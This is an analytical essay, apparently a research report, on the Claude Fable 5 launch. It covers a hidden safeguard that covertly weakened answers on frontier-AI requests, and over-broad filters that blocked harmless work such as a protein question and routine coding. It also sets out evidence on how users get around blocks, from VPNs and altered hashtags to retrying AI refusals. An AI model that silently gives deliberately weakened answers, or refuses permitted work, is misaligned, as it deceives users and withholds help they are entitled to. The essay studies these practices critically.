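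The launch post did not mention a fourth restriction, which appeared only in the system card, a 319-page technical document about the model. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the original text, in which Anthropic said it would limit Claude's effectiveness on requests "targeting frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced large language models. Anthropic's examples included designing chips for machine learning and building the systems that train a model across many computers.

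For these requests, Fable 5 would still answer, but less well than it could, and the user would not know. Anthropic mentioned that it could do this by altering the user's prompt before it reached the model, adjusting the model's internal activity as it generated the answer, or adding a small set of specially trained weights.

In the original system card, Anthropic explicitly contrasted the silent safeguard with the visible safeguards for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. Some coverage has therefore been wrong to describe it as a defence against distillation.

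| Subject of the request | What happened at launch | Notice | Anthropic's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation | Opus 4.8 answered | Yes | No fallback in more than 95% of sessions |
| Frontier model development | Fable 5 gave a weaker answer | No | About 0.03% of traffic affected |

The two estimates are hard to compare because a session can contain many requests. If every session had 50 requests and each affected session had one fallback, fallbacks in 5% of sessions would affect only 0.1% of requests.

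The 0.03% figure also doesn't measure how often the safeguard affected the users it reached. Anthropic expected the affected traffic to be concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If all organisations sent equal amounts of traffic, the safeguard would have weakened about 30% of the requests from that 0.1%. If the affected organisations sent ten times the average, the share would be about 3%, which is still large enough to worry a research team.

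AI researchers began objecting within hours of the release. In *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* (Interconnects), Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, called an AI that becomes less intelligent without notifying him "categorically misaligned". Goldman reports that safety experts who usually side with Anthropic also criticised the policy. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype used to justify monopolies.

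Anthropic gave in late on Wednesday evening, the day after the release, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. Flagged requests about frontier model development would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice to the user, like other flagged requests. On 11 June, Anthropic rewrote the relevant parts of its *System Card* (2026) and recorded the change in the card's changelog. The new version no longer includes the 0.03% estimate.

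### The case for silence

Anthropic explained its original choice in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*. It argued that people can probe a visible safeguard. Honest users learn from a notice what has happened, but someone trying to get past the filter also learns whether the latest attempt worked. The company therefore has to make a visible filter robust enough to withstand many attempts, which takes time. It can release the model sooner by making the filter very broad, but then the filter catches many harmless requests.

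People probing a silent filter can't easily tell when it has been triggered, so the company can make the filter narrower. Anthropic said this had allowed it to release Fable 5 quickly with very few false positives. If that is right, silence benefits honest users as well as the company, because fewer honest users lose access to the best model. Social media platforms make a similar argument for hiding bans from spammers.

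Anthropic also had reason not to rely on its terms of service, which already banned using Claude to develop competing models. A written rule restrains only people willing to follow it, and Anthropic was most worried about people who would ignore it. It expected little effect on everyone else. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, quotes the company's prediction of "minimal behavioral impact" apart from the model's reduced effectiveness at developing frontier models.

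The concern about probing was reasonable. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers found a way past the model's cybersecurity safeguards, which were visible. The US government imposed export controls on the model on 12 June after learning of this, and Anthropic suspended it for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality. In Anthropic's tests, less capable models could do everything the researchers had got Fable 5 to do. The company still trained a stricter classifier, which blocked the method more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

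Anthropic's account doesn't show that the notices helped the Amazon researchers, but the researchers' success did lead to more false positives, as one would expect from the argument for silence. A broad filter itself also gives some protection, because someone who gets slightly past it usually reaches only the safety margin of probably harmless requests. A company can therefore use a broad filter instead of secrecy, but it will then block people whose harmless requests fall within that margin.

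However, Anthropic told users about fallbacks in biology and cybersecurity, the areas where it most feared catastrophic misuse, and hid only the restriction on AI development. If silence were much safer, one would expect Anthropic to have used it in biology and cybersecurity first. The most likely explanation is that the visible filters for those two areas were ready and the one for AI development was not. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours on the visible safeguards before the launch without finding a general way to defeat them, so visible filters can be fairly robust.

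Anthropic called its choice "the wrong tradeoff" and told users, "You should have visibility into the safeguards we have in place, and why." It did not say that the silent safeguard had failed or that the company had been wrong about false positives. In fact, a spokesperson told Goldman that users might now see more false positives. The company still thought silence had the advantages it had claimed, but no longer thought they justified hiding the safeguard from users.

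### Errors that nobody reports

The day after the launch, a writer for the newsletter Understanding AI asked Fable 5, "What is protein?" The question triggered a fallback. The writer could see that this was absurd and reported it, and when the newsletter went out, the same question got a normal answer. Anthropic may have fixed the problem for other reasons, but the visible fallback gave the company a chance to hear about it. If Fable 5 had silently given a duller explanation of protein, the writer might not have noticed, and would probably have blamed the model if they had.

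Silent errors also distort research on the models. Critics worried that academics would be unable to benchmark Fable 5, because a test of AI development tasks might measure the weakened version. They would then publish a score that was too low, and nobody outside the company could correct it.

A company can also widen a silent safeguard without anyone noticing. Outsiders could not check that the affected share was 0.03% at launch, and they could not have detected a rise to 0.3%. Lambert feared that a company might go on to interfere silently with workplaces it considered unsafe, though he made clear that Anthropic had not done this. If a company widens a visible safeguard, users will complain.

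This is more worrying because a filter against rival AI developers, unlike one against biological weapons, protects the company's business as well as the public. Anthropic said it was concerned about speeding up developers with weaker safeguards. But it called the measures "competitive use safeguards" in a heading of its system card, and critics had some reason to doubt that safety was the only motive.

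A filter that withholds silently can harm honest users more than one that notifies them, even if it makes fewer mistakes, because each silent mistake can waste much more time. Suppose a researcher who is told that a filter blocked her harmless request spends five minutes rewording it or taking it to another model. If the filter silently weakened the answer instead, she might spend two hours looking for a fault in her own work. A filter that notifies users would then have to make more than 24 times as many mistakes as a silent one to waste more of honest users' time. These numbers are invented, and the comparison leaves out both the harm that a better-protected model might prevent and the time people lose worrying about answers that nobody has weakened.

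### Doubt about ordinary answers

An illustration shows how far this worry can spread. Suppose a company silently weakens one in ten of a researcher's requests. Weakened answers are poor 60% of the time, and ordinary answers are poor 15% of the time. Out of 1,000 requests, she would get:

| | Poor answers | Good answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Ordinary | 135 | 765 | 900 |
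| Total | 195 | 805 | 1,000 |

When she gets a poor answer, the chance that the company has weakened it is 60 out of 195, or 31%. If she blames the company for every poor answer, she will be wrong more than two-thirds of the time, and if she never blames it, almost a third of the time. With a reliable notice, she would know which answers the company had weakened.

The notice also helps her decide which answers to use. Suppose, as before, that she should act without checking only if more than 75% of answers are right, and that poor answers are wrong. Without notices, 80.5% of her answers are good and she can't sort them, so she will act on all of them, including the 60 poor ones that the company weakened. With notices, she can act on the unmarked answers, 85% of which are good, and check the marked ones, only 40% of which are good.

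Most people had much less reason to worry. If a company weakens 0.03% of a user's requests, and everything else is the same, only about 1 in 800 poor answers will be a weakened one. A person who asks for recipes can ignore the possibility. But users don't know their rate, and someone who believed that the company weakened 30% of her requests should conclude that a poor answer had a 63% chance of being a weakened one. As with shadowbanning, a reasonable person can become very suspicious if she starts from a high enough estimate.

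Anthropic had published the policy but hid each use of it. In Suchow and colleagues' terms, it was open about the process but not the outcome. Publishing only the process seems a fair compromise when the targets are spammers, because most people can be confident they aren't spammers. It works badly when honest people can't tell whether the policy applies to them. Much AI safety research, for example, uses the same methods as frontier model development. Learning about the policy left researchers in this field unsure whether it was being used on them, and Anthropic had given them no way to find out.

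Anthropic was still right to include the policy in the system card. Without the disclosure, users would have had fewer doubts, but only because they were mistaken about what they were getting, and a leak would have done more damage than the disclosure did.

### When the notice doesn't reach the user

A notice can remove doubt only if the person who needs it sees it. Under the revised rules in the system card, whether people see a notice depends on how they use Fable 5.

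| Where the request comes from | What happens when a filter flags it | How the user or developer can tell |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's website and apps | An Opus model answers | A notice names the model |
| A developer's own software | Fable 5 declines, unless the developer has set up a fallback | The response includes a category of reason, or a record of the fallback |
| Some other Claude products | An Opus model answers | The session records an event |

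In the last two cases, the notice goes to a program as data. The developer's customers will see it only if the developer shows it to them, and even the developer may not read every record from a long automated task.

This may explain some of what happened when Fable 5 returned in July. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) recalls that many users were sure the model had become less intelligent. A day later, an outside benchmarking firm showed that the model had not changed and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. Users were getting worse work, but they had mistaken the cause. The fallbacks were supposed to be visible by then, so some users either missed the notices or saw them without realising how much difference the switch made.

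In the earlier example, suppose the notice fails to appear for one in ten weakened answers. The poor answers without a notice then include 6 weakened ones and 135 ordinary ones. The chance that an unmarked poor answer was weakened falls from 31% to about 4%. An imperfect notice therefore removes most of the doubt, as long as users know that it usually works, though a user who has seen it fail once may trust it less.

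### False positives since the launch

Anthropic has kept the notices and spent the months since June trying to make the filters more accurate.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Reported effect on false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Fable 5 launches with broad filters | No rate published; fallbacks of all kinds in fewer than 5% of sessions |
| 11 June | The silent safeguard becomes a visible fallback | Anthropic warns of more |
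| 30 June | Stricter cybersecurity classifier | More in routine coding and debugging |
| 7 August | Narrower biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks in tests |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1, with new cybersecurity rules | About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per Claude Code session |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 | No rate on the product page |

These are real improvements, but the 60% reduction doesn't mean that the classifier makes 60% fewer mistakes. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* attributes part of the reduction to a rule change that allows the model to look for software vulnerabilities but not to write code that exploits them. Some of the requests that no longer trigger a fallback are therefore requests the old filter was meant to catch. The change helps users who want to find and fix vulnerabilities.

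According to the same post, the 85% figure covers harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine, not professional research. When Anthropic announced the new biology classifier in August, it said Fable 5 would still pass questions about virology, toxicology and molecule design to an Opus model. Someone who asks about lab results should now see far fewer notices, but a student who asks how chemists turned snake venom into a medicine might still get one.

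The remaining false positives measurably reduce performance. Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to approved users. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding ability, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Paddo attributes the gap to cybersecurity safeguards that triggered on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. In the system card for the new models, Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5.1's safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those of Claude Opus 5.

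Fable 5.2 keeps the same arrangement. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, flagged cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests go to Opus 5, and many requests in these areas still trigger a switch. Anthropic has also expanded the programmes that let organisations apply for looser safeguards (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). An approved biologist no longer has to depend on the classifier to label her harmless request correctly, although someone without an organisation may find it hard to apply.

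None of these figures covers the filter for frontier model development, so nobody outside Anthropic can say how many extra false positives the switch from silence to notices caused. But the record in biology and cybersecurity suggests that a company can greatly reduce false positives in a few months without hiding anything, so silence looks more like a way to release a model sooner than a lasting solution.

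### Announced fallbacks also caused anger

Telling users did not make the restrictions popular. Lambert noted that examples of oversensitive filters were already spreading online on launch day. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy". Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, mocked the idea of a model that couldn't help with cancer research and became "a bit dumb" about the AI side of Alzheimer's research. His complaint covered both the visible and the silent restrictions.

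Some critics nevertheless treated silent and visible withholding very differently. Lambert found the visible fallbacks frustrating, but thought Anthropic was within its rights and at least consistent. He asked why the company hadn't used the same method for AI research, and Anthropic adopted it there two days later. He praised the quick change, but wrote that it did not fully address the broken trust. Willison was also pleased about the new notices, but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction on AI development.

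This fits the prediction that silent withholding reduces trust more than announced withholding once users find out. The launch provided a rough comparison, because the same company used both methods in the same model on the same day. But the silent safeguard also covered a different subject. It restricted the critics' own field and protected Anthropic from competition, so AI researchers might have been almost as angry about a visible fallback if that had been the plan from the start. To separate the effect of silence from the effect of the subject, a company or research team would have to impose the same restriction on two groups of users and tell only one group in advance.

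Online outcry is also a poor guide to what ordinary users think. The loudest critics of Fable 5 were researchers and policy experts, while the silent safeguard was supposed to affect fewer than one organisation in a thousand. Most users probably never encountered it, and many may never have heard of it. Ethan Mollick, a professor who studies AI, focused on how well Fable 5 performed rather than on the restrictions. The complaints about ChatGPT's router came largely from Reddit threads and paying subscribers with strong preferences about models. No survey measured ordinary users' trust before and after either episode. The outcry does show that these decisions can lose a company the goodwill of experts, whose opinions may later influence other people.

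Users who are angry about a visible fallback at least know they can try another model. This is one reason notices may also increase attempts to get around the withholding.

### What the companies' own rules require

OpenAI's and Anthropic's published rules for their models differ on whether a model may hide that it is withholding help. Anthropic's constitution for Claude forbids the model from hiding this or presenting a deliberately weakened answer as its best.

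The silent safeguard in Fable 5 would have produced almost exactly the kind of answer that this rule forbids. Anthropic could reply that the rule is about Claude's own choices, and that here the company was interfering with the model from outside, perhaps without the model being aware of it. That might clear Claude of dishonesty, but the user would still receive a deliberately weakened answer. A disclosure rule protects users only if the company applies it to its own safeguards as well as to the model's behaviour. Since the reversal, Anthropic's stated practice for these filters has matched the rule.

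OpenAI's Model Spec makes an exception that lets a model pretend not to know something when a straight answer would reveal dangerous or confidential information. OpenAI did not need this exception for ChatGPT's router, because ChatGPT would name the model when asked. Turley compared the router to the system that already sent difficult questions to reasoning models, and said the router's goal was to give answers in line with the Model Spec. But the Model Spec does not specify how prominently a company should announce a switch, and a user who did not ask would not have learned about it.

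The exception has a better justification than the one Anthropic gave for its silent safeguard. If a user asks about a suspicious mixture of chemicals, even a single open refusal may confirm that the mixture is a weapon, which is what the company wants to withhold. If such cases are as rare as OpenAI expects, most users have no reason to doubt an ordinary "I don't know", though a chemist who often asks about unusual mixtures has more reason to wonder.

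A company could avoid the lie by refusing all questions of this type, dangerous or not, so that nobody could learn anything about a particular mixture from a refusal. The chemist would then know that the company was withholding an answer, but she would also lose the answers to many harmless questions.

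## When do users try to get around withholding?

Someone who knows a system is holding back an answer can accept this, ask again, go to a competitor or look for a way around the block. Companies worry most about workarounds, and Anthropic defended its silent safeguard partly by arguing that people can probe a visible one. Most of the evidence on who gets around blocks, and why, comes from censored websites, banned hashtags and age checks.

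### Why most people leave censorship alone

China's government blocks many foreign websites with the Great Firewall. People can get past it with a virtual private network (VPN), but Roberts (2017), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, cited surveys in which only 3–5% of urban residents reported using one.

Roberts, a political scientist, compares this kind of censorship to a tax. Anyone willing to spend some time or money can get the information, but most people aren't willing. In surveys of people who knew it was possible to get past the firewall but didn't do so, many said they had no reason to, didn't know how or found it too bothersome. Very few said they were afraid. Those who did get past it tended to be younger, richer, better educated and more interested in politics.

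Many people also don't know there is anything to get around. In a survey of urban residents, only half of the internet users knew the firewall existed, and Roberts thinks many people who run into censorship mistake it for a technical fault. In an interview with Stanford CIS, Roberts said that obvious censorship, by contrast, signals that the government is trying to hide something, which can draw people towards the banned information and give them a reason to look for a way to reach it.

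On this account, people get around a block when they notice it, want what is behind it and find the way round cheap. For someone who has noticed the block, one can write the other two conditions as a rough inequality. An attempt is worthwhile when:

p × (v − s) > c

Here v is the value of the blocked content, s is the value of the best substitute, p is the chance that the attempt works, and c is the time, money and risk it involves. Suppose a blocked article is worth 20 minutes of a reader's time, a similar article on an open site is worth 15, and an attempt has a 50% chance of working. She should try only if the attempt would take at most two and a half minutes, or at most ten if there were no substitute.

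In an experiment in Beijing, Chen and Yang gave two-thirds of the students 18 months of free access to tools for reaching blocked sites. Less than 5% of those who received no further encouragement used the tools to read foreign news. The experiment included about 1,400 students according to *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary from the Stanford research centre SCCEI, but 1,800 according to Quartz's *Access to the uncensored media changes Chinese views*.

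For the first four months, the researchers also sent some students newsletters about foreign websites, followed by news quizzes with small cash prizes. These students were 25% more likely to activate the tools, and their average time on the Chinese edition of *The New York Times* rose from almost nothing to 5.6 minutes a week. After the experiment, 52% of them were still interested in paying for access. Chen and Yang conclude that "demand is not permanently low". The students seem to have underestimated the value of the blocked news until they read some of it.

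A chatbot user who gets a refusal wanted the answer enough to ask for it. Low demand therefore can't explain as much of her behaviour as it does of the students', and the effort of trying again and the quality of the substitutes should matter more.

### When a block breaks a habit

China suddenly blocked Instagram on 29 September 2014, during large protests in Hong Kong. Roberts and William Hobbs believe the block led people in China to download millions of VPNs. They collected 419,279 Instagram posts from September and October that users had tagged with a location in mainland China. Every post made there after the block came from someone who had got past the firewall.

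The block cut the average number of people in the sample who posted each day almost in half, from 6,368 to 3,376. The 53% that remained is still a very large share in a country where so few people normally use a VPN. The figure compares daily totals and doesn't track individuals, and some of those who kept posting may already have had a VPN. Many probably did not, since several VPN apps jumped into the list of China's most downloaded iPhone apps on the day of the block.

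The people who stayed on Instagram had received more likes and comments before the block than those who left, so they had more to lose. They seem to have mostly wanted to keep using it as they had before, rather than to defy censorship. If the ban itself had made Instagram more appealing, one would expect new people to have joined, but the block did not attract them.

People in mainland China who got around the block on Instagram could reach other blocked sites too. The number of new Twitter accounts there jumped by more than 600% on the day of the block, although Twitter had been blocked since 2009. Nearly 80% of the accounts these newcomers first followed were about entertainment, the arts or sport, but within days some of the newcomers were also discussing the Hong Kong protests. Views of politically sensitive Chinese Wikipedia pages rose as well. Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway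 effect, because people who learn to get around one block for an innocent reason can then get around others.

Something similar could happen with chatbots. A filter that blocks many harmless requests gives people a reason to learn how to get past filters, and some may later use what they learned on requests that should be blocked. A company's satisfaction ratings could not reveal this harm from false positives. This is only a hypothesis, and it depends on whether a trick learned on one topic works on another, as a VPN works on different websites.

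Hobbs and Roberts expect the gateway effect to be strongest when a block is sudden, the blocked service has no good substitute, and evading the block carries little risk of punishment. They point out that China slowed Google down for years before blocking it completely in 2014, which may have weaned people off it without giving them an urgent reason to evade the firewall. A crisis can also raise demand for VPNs. According to Roberts, many more people used them in the days after the 2015 explosion in Tianjin. For AI, this suggests that people will try to get around a restriction more often when it is added to a product they use every day than when it is part of a new product.

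### Banned hashtags

In 2012, Instagram banned some hashtags popular in communities that promote eating disorders. People could still attach the tags to their posts, but searches no longer found them. Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016) describes a study led by doctoral student Stevie Chancellor of 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014.

People largely stopped using the banned tags, but they replaced 17 moderated tags with hundreds of altered ones, an average of about 40 for each original. Posts with the new tags got 15–30% more likes and comments than posts with the originals. These posts also mentioned self-harm, isolation and thoughts of suicide more often than other posts in the wider eating disorder community.

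Georgia Tech presents this as evidence that the ban made things worse, but these figures don't establish that. The people who follow a community to new tags are probably its most committed members, who would likely respond to each other more and post more disturbing material. Anyone who lost interest after the ban doesn't appear under the new tags. The ban failed to break up the community, but it may have either left a smaller and more intense group or made the existing members more active.

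All three conditions for evasion were present. The members noticed the ban, cared a great deal about staying in touch and could easily alter a tag. But they had to coordinate, because a new tag is useful only if other people recognise it. A chatbot user doesn't need anyone else to cooperate, so a chatbot's ban on particular words should be even easier to get around.

The researchers suggested letting people search for the tags and showing links to sources of help when they did. Instagram already did something similar with other tags, which stayed searchable but carried an advisory. People who can still see the content have no restriction to get around, but this approach doesn't help a company that thinks the content itself is too dangerous to show.

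### Britain's age checks

In July 2025, the United Kingdom began requiring online services to use effective age checks to keep children away from pornography and other harmful material. Daily VPN users rose from about 650,000 before 25 July to over 1.4 million in mid-August, according to figures from the regulator Ofcom reported by The Independent. *Children's circumvention behaviours online* (2026), a government-commissioned survey by BMG Research, reports that the number had dropped to 900,000 by November. About two-thirds of the increase had therefore disappeared by then.

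Nobody knows how many of the new VPN users were children. Some adults may have used VPNs because they didn't want to prove their age to a pornography site, even though the rule allowed them to use it.

In May 2026, BMG Research asked 2,299 children aged 11 to 17 about their own behaviour.

| Behaviour | Share of all children |
|---|---|
| Chose a site, app or game because it had no age check or an easy one | 53% |
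| Got around an age check at least once | 39% |
| Tried to get around one but never succeeded | 14% |
| Had ever used a VPN, for any reason | 26% |

Success was more common among children aged 13 or over (43%) than among those aged 11 or 12 (28%). It was also more common among children who had used a VPN (56%) than among those who had not (33%), and age doesn't fully explain this gap. Most children who had got around a check found it easy, and half had learned how from friends.

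In Ofcom research reported in PocketGamer.biz's *Ofcom warns children remain exposed to online safety risks*, only 5% of children said they had bypassed age gates, compared with BMG Research's 39%. Part of the gap must come from what each survey counted. BMG Research's figure includes simple checks, such as ticking a box to confirm one's age. Most of the circumvention children reported involved such checks, so the figure is weak evidence of how many children can defeat a strong one. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) concludes that circumvention appears low, but warns that some children may not have admitted to it.

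The children mostly wanted fairly ordinary things. Of those who had picked a platform because it had no age check, 52% were looking for games, 38% for messaging apps and 21% for adult content. The most common reason for using a VPN was privacy (30%), ahead of reaching age-restricted sites (22%). Counting all VPN use as evasion will therefore overestimate evasion.

Children also mostly understood what the checks were for. Among those who had encountered a check, 68% said it was meant to confirm they were old enough, and 56% connected it with protecting children from harmful or upsetting content. Those who had got around a check thought practical obstacles would be the best deterrents, such as checks that are harder to pass (44%), a permanent ban (40%) or a message to their parents (39%). So a good explanation may do little to stop someone who wants the content and has an easy way to get it.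 The survey can't show whether this is true, because it didn't compare children who had received an explanation with children who hadn't.

Many people went elsewhere. The Independent reports that Pornhub had 31% fewer unique visitors in August 2025 than in July. Ofcom found that some sites without checks became more popular, and that almost half of the pornography services children visited had no checks. A company that looked only at its own site could conclude that its check was working, even though many of its former visitors were watching the same material on sites with weaker checks or none.

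### What people do after an AI refusal

Conversation logs show that people argue with refusals more than with ordinary answers. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied 489,283 replies to AI answers from conversations that users had shared publicly or agreed to let researchers use. A language model sorted each reply by whether the user accepted the answer, checked it by asking for evidence or confirmation, or challenged it by disputing or correcting it. The main analysis covered 368,644 exchanges, and 2,159 of the AI answers in them contained a refusal.

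The relative risk ratio after a refusal was 1.83 for checking and 2.09 for challenging. The second figure means that the number of users who challenged the answer, divided by the number who accepted it, was 2.09 times as high after a refusal as after an ordinary answer, other things being equal. As an invented example, suppose that out of 100 people who reply to an ordinary answer, 71 accept it, 13 check it and 16 challenge it. With these ratios, out of 100 people who reply to a refusal, about 55 would accept it, 19 would check it and 26 would challenge it.

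| Reply | After an ordinary answer | After a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts | 71 | 55 |
| Checks | 13 | 19 |
| Challenges | 16 | 26 |

Among users who wanted information, the ratio for challenging was even higher, at 2.93, while the ratio for checking stayed at 1.83. These users may have been more certain that the chatbot should have answered.

However, a challenge isn't necessarily an attempt to get around a refusal. Someone who tells a chatbot that it has misread an innocent question is asking it to apply its rules properly. Biswas and Lin had no category for repeating or rewording a request. They also counted only exchanges in which the user responded to a claim or recommendation that could be checked, which probably excluded many bare refusals. Users who gave up or switched to a rival chatbot left no reply to analyse, so the logs can't be used to tell whether arguing is more common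 than leaving.

In the same data, users who had just challenged an answer challenged the next one 34.6% of the time, compared with 10.1% for users who had just accepted one. Most of this difference remained when the researchers shuffled the order of the replies within each conversation, which means some conversations are argumentative throughout. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users checked or challenged answers in about 70% or more of exchanges. This concentration is consistent with a persistent minority, but the data cover every kind of answer, and only a tiny share are refusals.

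Forum posts can't fill these gaps. Some of the Reddit users studied by Gao and colleagues tried nearly identical requests after a refusal, but people who switched to another product have little reason to post about it.

The prediction that most users give up or go elsewhere, while a motivated minority works around the block, fits Chinese censorship better than it fits age checks. In Britain, 37% of children had picked a platform because it had no check, but 53% had tried to get around a check at least once. The difference is probably that age checks take less effort to get around than Chinese censorship does. Asking a chatbot again takes only a few seconds, so in this respect a refusal is more like a tick-box age check than a national firewall.

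It therefore seems likely that many people try once more after a refusal and that few keep going. A second attempt takes almost no effort, and the user may think it has a fair chance of working. Each failure should lower her estimate of that chance, while switching to a competitor stays just as easy. If this is right, circumvention will look common in a count of users who ever retry and rare in a count of those who retry five times.

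### Harmless requests and harmful ones

Most repeated requests could come from people who want nothing harmful, even if people seeking harm are much more likely to try again. Suppose a filter blocks 1,000 users, 900 with harmless requests and 100 with harmful ones. If 40% of the first group and 80% of the second try again, the retries come from 360 users with harmless requests and 80 with harmful ones. A company that treated a second attempt as a sign of bad intentions would then be wrong about 82% of the people who retried.

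The proportion of retrying users who have harmful requests depends on how accurate the filter is. If the filter had blocked only 100 harmless users, 40 of them would have tried again, and two-thirds of the people retrying would have had harmful requests. A more accurate filter therefore annoys fewer people and makes a retry stronger evidence that the request is harmful.

Users try to get around withholding for different reasons. A medical student whose question about a toxin sets off a filter wants the company to correct a mistake. A novelist may understand the rule but think it shouldn't apply to fiction. A third person may only want to see whether the filter can be beaten, and a fourth may want to hurt someone. The rule exists to stop only the fourth, but all four might send similar follow-up messages.

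The number of attempts is also a poor measure of the danger. Eighty people looking for help with a crime may matter far more than 360 people with harmless questions. But a company can most easily help the larger group, because people with harmless questions would have no reason to evade the filter if they could get a legitimate answer.

### Would reasons, partial answers or verified access help?

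These three approaches should affect different parts of the decision to try again. A specific reason could persuade the user that the rule is firm, which would make success seem less likely. It could also show her how to correct a misunderstanding, which would make her more likely to try again. That would be a good result if her request was harmless. A company that judged its explanations by whether they reduced repeat requests might drop one that was helping people.

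Partial compliance gives the user a better substitute for the full answer than a refusal does. It may satisfy someone who wanted a general idea of how a toxin works, but it will not satisfy someone who wanted instructions for making it. Partial answers might therefore reduce attempts to get around withholding mainly among people with harmless requests. An announced fallback to a weaker model should have a similar effect if that model's answer is good enough. If the company hides that it left something out, fewer people will look for it, but only because they don't know it is missing.

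Verified access lets people prove they have a legitimate purpose and get the full answer. Britain's age checks are a large-scale example, letting adults who pass see restricted material. According to Ofcom, people completed more than 69 million checks on 32 services between July and December 2025. VPN use rose at the same time, which suggests that others preferred to evade the checks. Verification also requires people to share personal information, and only 22% of children who had completed an age check strongly trusted that theirs was secure. A biologist might have similar doubts about sending an AI company proof of employment.

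If verification is easy enough, the remaining attempts also become a better sign of harmful intent. Suppose 700 of the 900 harmless users in the earlier example get verified access and none of the harmful users do. Of the other 200 harmless users, 80 try again, alongside the same 80 harmful users. Harmless users then make up 50% of those who retry, down from 82%.

The experiments on refusals by Wester and colleagues, Zheng and colleagues, and Nahar and colleagues can't test these ideas, because they measured how people rated a response, not what people did next. A better experiment would give participants paid tasks on a chatbot that blocks something harmless, such as puzzle solutions, so that getting around the block would hurt nobody. Half the participants would need a solution, which the chatbot's rule forbids. The other half would need something the rule allows, such as a puzzle's history,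 but the filter would block their requests by mistake.

The researchers would randomly assign each participant to receive a refusal with no reason, a refusal with a specific reason, a partial answer with a note on what is missing, or an offer of full access after a short verification. Participants in the forbidden group would fail the verification. With everyone's consent, the researchers would record whether people stopped, clarified the request, repeated it, disguised it or opened another chatbot. The people classifying these actions should not know which response each participant received.

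If 40% of people try to get around a bare refusal, the experiment would need about 360 participants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 30%. Testing four responses on two kinds of task would take eight groups, or roughly 2,900 people. Paid participants may give up sooner than people who need an answer for their work, so a company should repeat the test on real requests that its filter has blocked by mistake. It could vary the reply at random and record who tried again, but it would have to ask the others whether they had given up or found the answer elsewhere.
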